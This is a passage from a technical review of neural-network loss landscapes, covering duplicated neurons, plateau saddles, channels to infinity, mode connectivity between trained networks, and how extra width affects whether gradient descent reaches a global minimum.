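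During training, neurons often gather into groups with similar outputs, a tendency called condensation. According to *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), its strength depends on the optimiser and on settings such as the learning rate. Condensation can occur even when the network's loss is far from zero.

Stopping training early also makes it harder to tell where a network has ended up. Martinelli and colleagues found that neurons in the higher layers of deep students line up with the teacher's only at losses too low to reach in practice, which is why their method recovers one layer at a time. A large network stopped at an ordinary loss could be near an expansion manifold even if this can't be seen from its weights.

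### Duplicates at a positive loss

Neurons can also duplicate one another in networks that have failed to fit the data. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses two-neuron ReLU students of two-neuron teachers, with unlimited Gaussian data, no biases and output weights always set to minimise the loss. If the teacher's output weights have opposite signs, the loss has local minima at which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. These minima do not exist if the signs are the same.

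A more general mechanism starts from a narrow network that has finished training at a positive loss. Replacing a neuron that has input weights w and output weight a with two copies that have output weights γa and (1 − γ)a gives a wider network that computes the same function and has zero gradient for every value of γ. Varying γ therefore traces a line of symmetry-induced critical points, which Fukumizu and Amari first described in 2000.

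Training can settle on this line only if the loss rises when the two copies move apart. Let their input weights become w + (1 − γ)δ and w − γδ. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and the second-order change is ½γ(1 − γ)·a·σ″(w·x)·(δ·x)². The loss therefore changes by

½γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ,

where the matrix B is the average over the training data of a·σ″(w·x) × (the slope of the loss with respect to the output) × xxᵀ. The outcome depends on the eigenvalues of B:

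| Eigenvalues of B | Where the line consists of local minima |
|---|---|
| All positive | Between γ = 0 and γ = 1 |
| All negative | Below γ = 0 and above γ = 1 |
| Both signs | Nowhere |

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues call a stable stretch of such a line a plateau saddle (*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, 2025). The loss is constant along the stretch, and gradient descent can escape at its ends.

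To measure how often training stops at plateau saddles, they fitted networks of one to five hidden neurons to a function of two inputs, following the gradient precisely until it vanished. They used between 100 and 1,600 random starts for each width. When the neurons had no biases, between 10% and 30% of the runs ended on plateau saddles. These networks contained neurons with identical input weights, and networks of different widths ended at exactly the same loss because they computed the same function.

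Adding biases removed almost all the plateau saddles. A bias acts as one more input, so B gains a row and a column, and all of its eigenvalues must still have the same sign. For networks with several outputs or several hidden layers, a theorem of Petzka and Sminchisescu also requires a second matrix to be zero, which is unlikely in practice. Exact duplicates at a positive loss therefore occur mostly in very small networks without biases.

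A network on a plateau saddle lies on an expansion manifold, but one built from a poor solution of a narrower network. Its duplicated neurons look the same as those of a network at a global minimum, and only the loss distinguishes the two networks.

### Channels to infinity

Networks with biases often finish training with neurons that are nearly identical. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues traced many of these to what they call channels to infinity. In a channel, the input weights of two neurons converge while their output weights diverge, one to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

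The large output weights nearly cancel, and what remains is useful to the network. Give the two neurons input weights w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length one and ε is small. Write their output weights as c/2 + g/(2ε) and c/2 − g/(2ε), so that they add up to c and differ by g/ε. Together the neurons contribute

(c/2) × [σ((w + εΔ)·x) + σ((w − εΔ)·x)] + g × [σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)] / (2ε).

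As ε shrinks, the first term approaches c·σ(w·x), the output of a single neuron. The second term contains the difference of two nearby values of σ divided by the distance between them, so it approaches a derivative. In the limit the pair computes

c·σ(w·x) + g·(Δ·x)·σ′(w·x).

The last part is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input, g·(Δ·x), by a gate, σ′(w·x). For softplus, the gate is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. No finite number of neurons with the same input weights could produce this term.

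For softplus neurons with one input and w = c = g = Δ = 1, the pair approaches its limit quickly:

| ε | Input weights | Output weights | Output at x = 2 | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 3.9163 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 5.5 and −4.5 | 3.8896 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 50.5 and −49.5 | 3.8885 | 0.00001 |

The error and the remaining gap in the loss both shrink in proportion to ε². Since the output weights differ by D = g/ε, the gap is proportional to 1/D² and the slope along the channel to 1/D³, so doubling D makes the slope eight times smaller. In the experiments, precise gradient-following solvers never came to rest in a channel, but they also never reached values of 1/ε beyond a few hundred.

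Common optimisers stall much earlier. The curvature across the channel grows as 1/ε², and gradient descent with a fixed step size becomes unstable once the largest curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size. A weight penalty also stops the drift, because beyond some point increasing the weights raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss. A network stalled in a channel has finite weights and an almost flat direction, so it appears to be at an ordinary flat minimum.

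In one of their examples, two neurons without biases, using the smooth step function erf, fit a target made of two shifted steps. The loss approaches its lower limit along a channel, but no finite setting of the four weights reaches that limit, so this network has no global minimum in the usual sense. Theorems that start from an existing zero-loss solution don't apply to it.

Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained 4,420 networks on five kinds of regression function to measure how common channels are. Most networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons. They counted a run as ending in a channel if its weights had grown very large, two neurons had almost parallel input weights, and over 90% of each weight update lay along the channel. They found channels for every kind of function, more often for rougher ones, and in every layer of networks with three hidden layers. The training losses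 were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel isn't necessarily bad.

Near-duplicate neurons therefore don't prove that a network sits on the expansion manifold. Merging them is a better test, because two true copies can be replaced by one neuron with the sum of their output weights without changing the function. Merging a channel pair keeps c·σ(w·x) but deletes the gated linear unit, so in the softplus example the output at x = 2 would fall from 3.89 to 2.13.

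A channel pair with c = 0 has nearly equal input weights and opposite output weights, so it closely resembles a cancelling pair of zero-type neurons. In the student networks of Şimşek and colleagues, the apparent cancelling pairs are unlikely to be channels, because the loss is below 10⁻¹⁶ and the four-neuron teacher contains no gated unit for a channel to imitate. Networks trained on ordinary data to an ordinary loss have no teacher for comparison. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues expect channels in large models too, including the fully connected layers of transformers, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

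## Whether large trained networks are joined by low-loss paths

Sorting a network's neurons into copies and zero-type neurons requires a known teacher or a loss very close to zero. An ordinary image classifier or language model has neither, and its minimal width is also unknown. For large networks, researchers instead train the same architecture twice from different random starts and search for a path between the two sets of weights along which the loss stays low. Such paths usually exist. This finding is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution that a training run reaches.

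### Searching for a path

Two groups found these paths independently in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, kept the two trained networks w₁ and w₂ fixed and trained the path between them. Their simplest path has one bend. It runs straight from w₁ to a third weight setting θ, then straight from θ to w₂, and only θ can change. They also used a smooth curve,

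φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Each training step picks a random t, builds the network φ(t), computes its gradient on a batch of data and passes that gradient to θ in proportion to θ's share of the mixture. Repeating this lowers the average loss along the path.

The table compares the straight line with the smooth curve. The loss includes a weight penalty. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the last three networks are deep image classifiers.

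| Network, dataset | Training loss at the ends | Worst on the line | Worst on the curve | Test error at the ends | Worst on the line | Worst on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.569 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

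On the straight line between two trained VGG-16 networks, accuracy drops to the level of guessing among ten classes. The curve between them is about one and a half times as long as the line, and its worst network is about as good as the endpoints. The curves are not unique. When two one-bend paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks were trained with different random seeds, their bends were 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart.

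*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method from molecular physics. It places a chain of weight settings along the straight line between the two networks. Each setting moves to reduce the loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so it can't slide towards an endpoint. The method then spaces the settings evenly again and adds new ones where the loss between two neighbours is higher than expected.

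The search can settle on a poor route, so the highest loss on the path it finds is only an upper bound on the lowest maximum loss achievable between the two networks. Draxler and colleagues had ten networks per architecture, and could often replace a poor path from A to C with a path from A to B followed by one from B to C. The highest loss on the combined path is the higher of the two paths' maximum losses.

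Whether the paths between large trained networks count as flat depends on what their loss is compared with. For a DenseNet (an image classifier in which later layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones) on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the endpoints and 0.0046 at the highest point of the paths. That peak is almost six times the endpoint loss but 1/500 of an untrained network's loss of 2.3. On CIFAR-100, the loss for the same architecture rose from 0.0101 to 0.0808, the largest proportional increase in the study. Test error rose by 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100.

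When Garipov and colleagues widened the fully connected layers of an image classifier from 300 to 1,000 neurons, the worst loss on the curve moved closer to that of the endpoints, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between them. Draxler and colleagues found lower barriers in wider networks and especially in deeper ones. They also describe an earlier experiment with one hidden layer, in which high barriers at three neurons disappeared when the layer had more.

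### Different functions along the path

The networks on these paths compute different functions, whereas those on the expansion manifold of one solution all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues tested this with ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks and gain accuracy only if the networks make different mistakes. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of one endpoint and a network 40% of the way along the curve had as low an error as an ensemble of the two endpoints. An ensemble of 50 networks from a one-bend path had an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the two endpoints combined.

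The endpoints also compute different functions. Draxler and colleagues found at most a 70% overlap between the test images that two of their ResNets or DenseNets misclassified. Neither network is therefore a reordering of the other, and no sequence of slides and transfers connects them, so the one-neuron theorem does not cover such pairs. The paths are more like those in the sublevel-set theorems, which also pass through networks with different functions.

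Symmetries can also produce curves that connect networks, but the loss may rise along them even when accuracy stays constant. Garipov and colleagues describe such a curve for ReLU networks without normalisation layers. Multiplying every weight matrix by t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ scales the outputs of an n-layer network by tⁿ, so the predicted class stays the same as t falls from 1 towards 0. Any two such networks can be joined by following these paths to the origin, and accuracy stays constant along each path except at the origin. However, the cross-entropy loss rises to that of a uniform guess, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for ten classes, so constant accuracy along a path is weak evidence of a low-loss connection.

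Other symmetries keep the loss exactly constant. Zhao and colleagues explain that in a two-layer network without an activation function, one can multiply the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by that matrix's inverse. Suppose such a network must compute f(x) = x. With one neuron, the weights must satisfy aw = 1, and the solutions form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. With two neurons, w = (cos θ, sin θ) and a = (cos θ, sin θ) are a solution for every θ, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Turning θ from 0 to 180 degrees moves the first neuron from w = a = 1 to w = a = −1, so one spare neuron again joins the pieces, this time along a smooth arc. But a curve built from symmetries never changes the function, so it can't join two separately trained networks that make different predictions.

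### Straight lines and the permutation conjecture

The loss barrier measures how much worse the straight line is than its endpoints:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if B is close to zero. B is 0.062 between the two orderings of the three-point sigmoid solution, and swapping one network's neurons back brings it to zero.

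Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering neurons also removes the barrier between separately trained networks. In the version given by *REPAIR* (2022), if the networks are wide enough, any two solutions that SGD finds with high probability can be reordered so that the barrier between them is close to zero. Almost all solutions that training reaches would then lie in a single basin once their neurons are suitably reordered.

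This claim is much stronger than the one-neuron theorem because it covers networks with different functions and requires the paths to be straight, but it is also weaker, since it is approximate and concerns only the solutions that SGD tends to find.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the conjecture. In the weak version, every pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them. In the strong version, each network has a single reordering, and all the reordered networks are connected to one another. Aligning networks B and C with network A does not ensure that B and C are aligned with each other, so experiments on pairs support only the weak version.

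Testing either reading requires a way to find good reorderings. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the one that brings the two networks' weights closest together. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the inner product of the two. For example, if network A has neurons with (input, output) weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), and network B has (2.9, −1) and (1.1, 2), matching them in the given order gives an inner product of (2.9 − 2) + (3.3 − 2) = 2.2. Matching them crosswise gives (1.1 + 4) + (8.7 + 1) = 14.8, so the method swaps B's neurons. With one hidden layer, standard algorithms solve this matching problem exactly. In deeper networks, the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, so the method improves the order of one layer at a time.

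With this approach, Ainsworth and colleagues found a straight path with no barrier between separately trained ResNets. On CIFAR-10, however, reordering reduced the barrier enough only when ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width, or VGG-16 four times. Both dimensions of a weight matrix grow with width, so 32 times the width means about 1,000 times as many weights. The researchers also constructed a counterexample showing that linear connectivity depends on the training procedure, not only on the architecture.

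Part of the barrier comes from what *REPAIR* calls variance collapse. If the signals of two matched neurons have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, their average has variance v(1 + ρ)/2. Imperfect matches therefore reduce the variance, and the effect accumulates with depth until neurons in the later layers give almost the same output for every image. Renormalising the activations of the averaged network restores the variance.

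### Averaging very wide networks without reordering

Width is usually thought to matter because the neurons in a wider layer can be ordered in more ways, so an ordering that aligns two networks is more likely to exist. Ito, Yamada and colleagues tested this in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* by training pairs of networks and averaging their weights without reordering the neurons. As the width grew, the accuracy of the averaged network rose towards that of the originals. Randomly reordering the neurons before averaging made little difference.

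The midpoint barriers are averages over three pairs. The fully connected networks and VGG-11 were 16 times their normal width, and ResNet-20 was 32 times its normal width.

| Network, dataset | Accuracy lost, no reordering | Accuracy lost, reordered | Loss barrier, no reordering | Loss barrier, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 points | 0.0 points | 0.013 | −0.003 |
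| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Reordering helps at smaller widths. At these larger widths, it increased the barrier in three of the four cases, although the results varied a good deal between pairs. The barriers without reordering are small, but most are not zero.

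The loss barriers in the table also include a correction. Before it, the averaged networks predicted the right class but gave it too little probability, so their loss stayed well above that of the originals. To correct this, Ito and colleagues multiplied the networks' outputs by a constant before the softmax, the function that converts outputs into probabilities. They estimated the best constant from 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%. Multiplying the outputs by a constant is equivalent to multiplying the last layer's weights by it, so the corrected networks lie on a slightly bent path rather than on the straight line between the originals. This path is simple to construct, but the uncorrected loss still rises along the straight line.

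Their explanation is that the averaged network contains both originals side by side. It rests on two conditions for networks A and B:

- **Separate signals.** Applying ReLU to a weighted average of the two networks' signals gives the same result as averaging after ReLU. This holds if the neurons active in A are mostly silent in B.
- **No crosstalk.** The weights of B turn the signals of A into zero, and the weights of A do the same to the signals of B.

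Write W for the weights of the second layer and z for the signals that it receives from the first. In the averaged network, the second layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) × ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B),

because the cross terms W_A z_B and W_B z_A vanish. Each further layer halves the signal again. In general, layer ℓ of the network λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B outputs λ^ℓ times A's output plus (1 − λ)^ℓ times B's. The averaged network therefore makes the same predictions as an ensemble of A and B.

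This also explains the correction. With four layers of weights, the averaged network's outputs are 1/16 of the sum of the originals' outputs, or 1/8 of their average. If there are two classes and the ensemble outputs 4 for the right one and 0 for the other, it gives the right class a probability of 98%. Dividing the outputs by eight lowers this to 62%. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20, normalisation layers undo much of the shrinkage in outputs. The weighting also shifts quickly along the line, with network A accounting for 81/82 of the ensemble at λ = 0.75.

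Ito and colleagues measured both conditions and found that they hold better as width grows. In very wide networks, the signals entering most neurons were close to zero on all inputs, and the few active neurons in one network rarely coincided with those in the other. They attribute this to low-rank weight matrices, which both greater width and weight decay encourage.

Width alone does not guarantee that the loss stays flat along the straight line between two trained networks. Weight decay was also essential. The main experiments used a strength of 0.003, but at 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers and both conditions failed. Barriers also remained in every case except MNIST when Ito and colleagues trained with Sophia, an optimiser that estimates curvature, though they did not retune its settings.

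Reordering makes the weights of the two networks similar, so their average resembles each of them. Averaging without reordering works by nearly the opposite mechanism, when the weights are so different that the networks do not interfere with each other.

### Barriers without exact permutation symmetry

If interchangeable neurons cause the barriers, removing the permutation symmetry should remove the barriers. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, examined networks in which every weight is a fixed number plus a trainable part, with some trainable parts switched off. The fixed numbers and the choice of which parts are switched off differ from neuron to neuron but are the same in every training run, so neurons can no longer be swapped freely.

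When the fixed numbers were large, straight lines between separately trained fully connected networks had almost no barrier, even without matching their neurons. The barriers between ResNets also fell, but less. When the fixed numbers were zero and only the switches distinguished the neurons, the barriers remained high, even though the exact symmetry was gone. Matching the neurons afterwards lowered these barriers about as much as in ordinary networks.

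Bürgin and colleagues attribute this to the data. A neuron with no input from one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, so on real images it can still do another neuron's job. How much larger its weights must be to do so matters because training with weight decay favours small weights. Large fixed numbers make the swap require much larger weights and give each neuron the same role in every run, but they also restrict what the network can learn.

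Greater width weakens such fixed roles, because more neurons share the same space. When m neurons have random fixed numbers and the data vary in k dimensions, the guaranteed gap between the two most similar neurons shrinks as m^(−2/k). For 64 neurons, this factor is 0.016 with two dimensions and 0.77 with 32. In an experiment of that width, accuracy at the midpoint of the straight line was lower than at the endpoints by 46.4 percentage points for two-dimensional data, 15.7 for eight dimensions and 6.1 for 32.

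These results bear on the exact symmetry theorems because many neurons in a wide layer can nearly replace one another on the data, even when no swap leaves the function unchanged for all inputs. Counting only a solution's exact copies therefore understates how many low-loss alternatives it has.

### Transformers and different optimisers

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language model GPT-2 with about 30 million weights on five text datasets. They started from a matching method that Theus and colleagues developed for transformers in 2025. The method reorders the attention heads and neurons. It also rotates the vectors that carry information from layer to layer, because transformers also have this continuous symmetry.

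Matching alone did not make the loss flat along the straight lines. For models trained with AdamW, the barrier was between 0.26 and 0.45, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues then added one trainable bend, as in the 2018 method, and the barrier fell to between 0.04 and 0.06. At a barrier of 0.45, the model gives the correct next word or word fragment about 36% less probability, on a geometric average, than the endpoints' losses would suggest. At 0.06, it gives about 6% less.

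Results were similar with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. The barriers were between 0.18 and 0.43 on straight lines and between 0.01 and 0.06 on paths with a bend. The loss also stayed low along a path between an AdamW model and a Muon model. It was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and at most 3.55 at the reported points in between.

In a narrow network, the solutions found by two optimisers may not be joined by a low-loss path. If training with weight decay converges, AdamW limits the size of the largest weight, while Muon limits how much a weight matrix can stretch any input. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset on which these different limits lead the two optimisers to solutions in disconnected parts of the zero-loss set.

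The inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, with non-zero targets for both, and the network has two ReLU neurons without biases. Each neuron can respond to at most one input in a pair, so to fit both targets, the two neurons must respond to different inputs. To exchange inputs, a neuron would have to pass through a point where it responds to neither. The other neuron can't respond to both, so the network would output zero for an input whose target is not zero. With d pairs, there are 2ᵈ ways to divide the inputs between the neurons, and each gives a separate piece of the set of global minima. In this example, the loss on any path between the AdamW solution and the Muon solution must reach at least 1/2.

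Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, the zero-loss solutions that satisfy a given optimiser's limit conditions form a connected set. For Muon, a width of four times the number of possible activation patterns is enough. The sets for two optimisers may be disjoint, but at large width they are joined by a zero-loss path that runs outside both.

### Stars and larger connected regions

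A path with one bend can also be seen as two low-loss straight lines, one from each trained network to the same third network at the bend. The third network may differ from pair to pair. A set is star-shaped if at least one member can be joined to every other member by a straight line that stays in the set. Sonthalia and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the solutions form a star-shaped set once neuron order is taken into account. This is a weaker claim than the strong reading of the permutation conjecture, which requires a low-loss line between every two solutions.

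Low-loss regions can also have more than one dimension. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, joined many independently trained networks through simplexes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. Any two points in a simplex can be joined by a straight line that stays inside it, and several simplexes together form a low-loss region containing all the trained networks. This result is compatible with a star-shaped set of solutions but does not establish that the set is star-shaped, because its centre would also need straight low-loss paths to solutions that were not used to find it.

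### Spare neurons in large networks

Draxler and colleagues suggested that redundancy could explain the paths they found, three years before the one-neuron theorem. In their example, a third neuron lets the two hidden neurons of an XOR network trade places, which is the slide-and-transfer route in a different form. This shows how a path could arise in a network with spare neurons, but they did not check whether the paths in their ResNets and DenseNets use spare neurons.

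Several other mechanisms predict the same flat paths, so finding a path does not show which mechanism produced it. Networks that still perform well after half their neurons are removed are connected whether or not any neurons are duplicates. The two networks may use different neurons, as in the experiments of Ito and colleagues. Or there may be far more weights than training examples, which leaves many ways to change the weights while keeping a good fit.

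The path also does not show that the exact global minima are connected. The search finds a curve whose loss is low at the points measured, though usually somewhat higher than at the endpoints. The search often includes a weight penalty, which rules out the ordinary slide move. The endpoints may not be minima either. On the VGG-16 curve of Garipov and colleagues, the lowest training loss was 0.028, compared with about 0.04 for the trained networks at the ends. The result therefore concerns a sublevel set at a practical loss.

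There is less direct evidence about spare neurons in large networks. The widest networks of Ito and colleagues had nearly silent neurons, which resemble the idle neurons that weight decay leaves at a minimum of the penalised loss. But these networks were 16 to 32 times the normal width and trained with strong weight decay, and a silent neuron is not a duplicate of another neuron. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the noise in SGD draws networks towards settings with identical or vanished neurons, an effect they call stochastic collapse.

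A more direct test would follow a low-loss path and check, at each point, whether some neurons are idle or can be merged without changing the network's outputs. If spare neurons make the path possible, such neurons should appear where the path moves one network's features into new positions. Neither of the 2018 studies reports this test.

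## Whether extra width helps gradient descent reach a solution

Connected global minima do not guarantee that gradient descent finds one of them. Take a loss with only two weights,

L(u, v) = u² × ((u − 5)² + v² + 2).

The bracket is never below 2, so the loss is zero exactly where u = 0, and the global minima form one straight line. There is also a local minimum at u = 4.5, v = 0, with a loss of 45.6. Any path from there to the line must reach a loss of at least 54, the loss at the saddle point u = 3, v = 0. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the line if it starts at (2, 1), but ends at the local minimum if it starts at (6, 1).

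The sigmoid network for the three training points 0, 1 and 2 has the same defect. A network of any width can reproduce the best single neuron, which has a loss of 0.0039, by giving all its neurons the input weight 0.56 and splitting the output weight among them. If every share is positive, the loss rises when the copies' input weights move apart, because the matrix B for duplicated neurons is a single positive number here, about 0.0095. These settings are therefore local minima at every width, even when there are enough spare neurons to connect all the reorderings of the zero-loss solution.

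A path that never raises the loss leads out of this local minimum. It moves all the output weight to one copy, gradually changes an idle copy's input weight to 3, and then gives that idle copy a negative output weight, which lowers the loss. Gradient descent does not find this path because the gradient is zero where the path begins. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that theorems of this kind rule out strict local minima, which are lower than everything around them, but not local minima with a flat direction.

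### Students of width 5 and width 45

Extra width helps in experiments. Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks to match a four-neuron teacher, starting from 50 random initialisations at width 5 and 50 at width 45. They used the same grid of 1,681 inputs and the same two optimisers as in their width-ten experiment. All the width-45 students reached a global minimum, but only a fraction of the width-5 students did.

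They found the same pattern with three hidden layers. The teacher had four neurons in each layer, and they fitted it to a formula made of sines, cosines and polynomials. The fit was not exact, but the students learned from the teacher's outputs, so a zero-loss solution existed. Students with many extra neurons always found one, and students with few typically did not.

The connection between reordered solutions can't account for this difference, because it already exists at width 5.

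Şimşek and colleagues suspect that saddle points hinder gradient descent. To look for signs of this, they trained one-hidden-layer networks of several widths on 10,000 MNIST images, computing every gradient on all the images so that random sampling could not cause fluctuations. In narrow networks, the gradient shrank and then grew again while the loss stayed on a plateau, as it would if training approached a saddle and then escaped. The plateau was shorter in wider networks, and in the widest ones the gradient zigzagged through many brief dips. This evidence is indirect, since a small gradient can have other causes and they did not locate the saddles.

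### Critical points inherited from narrower networks

Their explanation relies on symmetry-induced critical points, which a wide network inherits from one that is too narrow to fit the data. Fukumizu and Amari duplicated a single neuron. Şimşek and colleagues extend the result to any pattern of copies, in which each copy takes a share β of the original output weight and the shares add up to 1. If the narrow network's gradient is zero, the wider network's gradient is zero too:

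- The slope of the loss with respect to a copy's output weight depends only on the network's errors and the copy's input weights. Both are the same as before, so the slope is still zero.
- The slope with respect to a copy's input weights is β times the original neuron's slope, which is also zero.

The slope with respect to an idle neuron's output weight, by contrast, is usually not zero, because it depends on the neuron's input weight, which can take any value. In the three-point example, when an idle neuron is added to the best single neuron, the slope is zero if the idle neuron's input weight is 0.56, but about 0.0098 if it is 3. Adding idle neurons therefore keeps a global minimum a global minimum, but it generally gives gradient descent a way down from a worse critical point.

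If the narrow network is at a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, every duplicated version is at one too, because the downhill direction carries over. If the narrow network is at a local minimum, the duplicated versions can be at saddles or local minima. Şimşek and colleagues leave open whether they are usually at saddles.

Şimşek and colleagues prove that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never makes two different neurons identical in finite time. Gradient flow can therefore pass near a symmetry-induced critical point and leave again, or converge to one as time goes to infinity, but it can't reach one in finite time.

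### Counting saddles against minima

At width m, the critical points made from one critical point of width r form separate flat pieces. Each piece corresponds to a way of assigning the m neurons to the r originals so that every original has at least one copy. The number of pieces is

G(r, m) = Σ m! / (k₁! … k_r!),

summed over all numbers of copies k₁, …, k_r that are at least 1 and add up to m. An equivalent formula counts all r^m assignments and corrects for those that leave an original without a copy. For three originals and five neurons, this gives

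G(3, 5) = 3⁵ − 3 × 2⁵ + 3 = 150.

Şimşek and colleagues compare G with T(r*, m), the number of pieces in the connected set of global minima. The table shows the sum of G over all widths below r*, on the assumption that each narrower network has exactly one critical point apart from reorderings.

| Minimal width | Actual width | Pieces of global minima | Pieces of critical points | Ratio of critical points to minima |
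|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 360 | 150 + 30 + 1 = 181 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 10 | 20,479,560 | 57,003 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 45 | 5.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 6 | 7 | 20,160 | 27,133 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 239,500,800 | 1,383,131,773 | 5.8 |

With h spare neurons and a large minimal width, the critical points inherited from networks of width r* − k outnumber the minima by a factor of about

(r*)ᵏ / (2ᵏ × (h + 1) × … × (h + k)).

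For one spare neuron and k = 1, this is r*/4, or 25 when the minimal width r* is 100. When m is much larger than r*, the ratio of all these critical points to minima is at most ((r* − 1)/r*)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as the network widens. Şimşek and colleagues conclude that saddles become numerous in slightly widened networks but matter little in very wide ones.

### Whether the counts explain the failures

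The counts do not fit the experiment they are meant to explain. For a four-neuron teacher, global minima outnumber critical points by two to one at width 5, yet many training runs fail at that width. Under the table's assumption, saddles outnumber global minima with one extra neuron only when the minimal width is six or more.

The assumption that there are few distinct critical points is doubtful. If the three-neuron network had three distinct critical points instead of one, those alone would add 450 pieces at width 5, more than the 360 pieces of minima. The bound for very wide networks also allows only one distinct critical point at width r* − 1 and, for a four-neuron teacher, at most three each at widths two and one. Şimşek and colleagues do not measure these numbers, but Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues note that the number of distinct minima can grow exponentially with width.

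The choice of which critical points to count matters more in deeper networks. For several hidden layers, Şimşek and colleagues compare the minima with critical points from networks that are narrower by the same amount in every layer. With three hidden layers of five neurons and a minimal width of four, the leading ratio of critical points to minima is (150/360)³, or 0.07, which would make training easier than with one hidden layer. But training their slightly widened deep students typically failed. If we also include networks that are narrower in only one or two layers, again with one critical point each, there are 60,794,461 pieces of critical points and 46,656,000 pieces of minima, a ratio of 1.3.

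A more basic problem is that the number of pieces does not determine how likely training is to reach one. That likelihood depends on how many random starts lead to each piece, and a few pieces could attract most of them. All the pieces also have far fewer dimensions than the space around them. For a student of width 5, the space has 15 dimensions, one per weight, while pieces of both kinds have only one to four. Many pieces also lie in parts of the space that a given run never enters. Şimşek and colleagues show that when each neuron has only one trainable weight, gradient flow never changes the order of the neurons, so it can reach only critical points with the same order as its starting point.

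A saddle should only slow training, because gradient methods escape saddles that have a downhill direction, though this can take very long. In a version of the experiment with sigmoid neurons, Şimşek and colleagues describe a failed student network of width 5 as stuck at a local minimum, so proliferating saddles do not directly explain that failure.

### Turning a local minimum into a saddle

Duplicating neurons can also help gradient descent escape a local minimum that would trap it in a narrow network, if the duplicated versions of that minimum in the wider network are saddles.

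Safran and colleagues studied this effect in their teacher-student setup, where ReLU students have all output weights fixed at 1. Safran and Shamir had earlier run experiments on the same problem and found that gradient descent tended to get stuck in local minima when the student was as wide as the teacher. It got stuck much less often when the student had one extra neuron, and never when it had two, in students of up to 20 neurons.

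Safran and colleagues split a neuron with weight vector w into two neurons with weight vectors αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1, so that the pair computes the same function as the original. They proved that every non-global local minimum has at least one neuron whose split turns the minimum into a saddle for every such α. The theorem applies when the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most the teacher's width.

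They could not prove that every local minimum meets the condition on lengths, so they tested this experimentally. For every teacher width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary random weights and 100 times from much larger ones. Every local minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any one of its neurons produced a saddle.

The theorem does not explain the whole improvement, because it covers only points of the wider network that come from splitting a neuron. The wider network may have new local minima of other kinds, though Safran and Shamir's experiments suggest that these are rarer and less of an obstacle.

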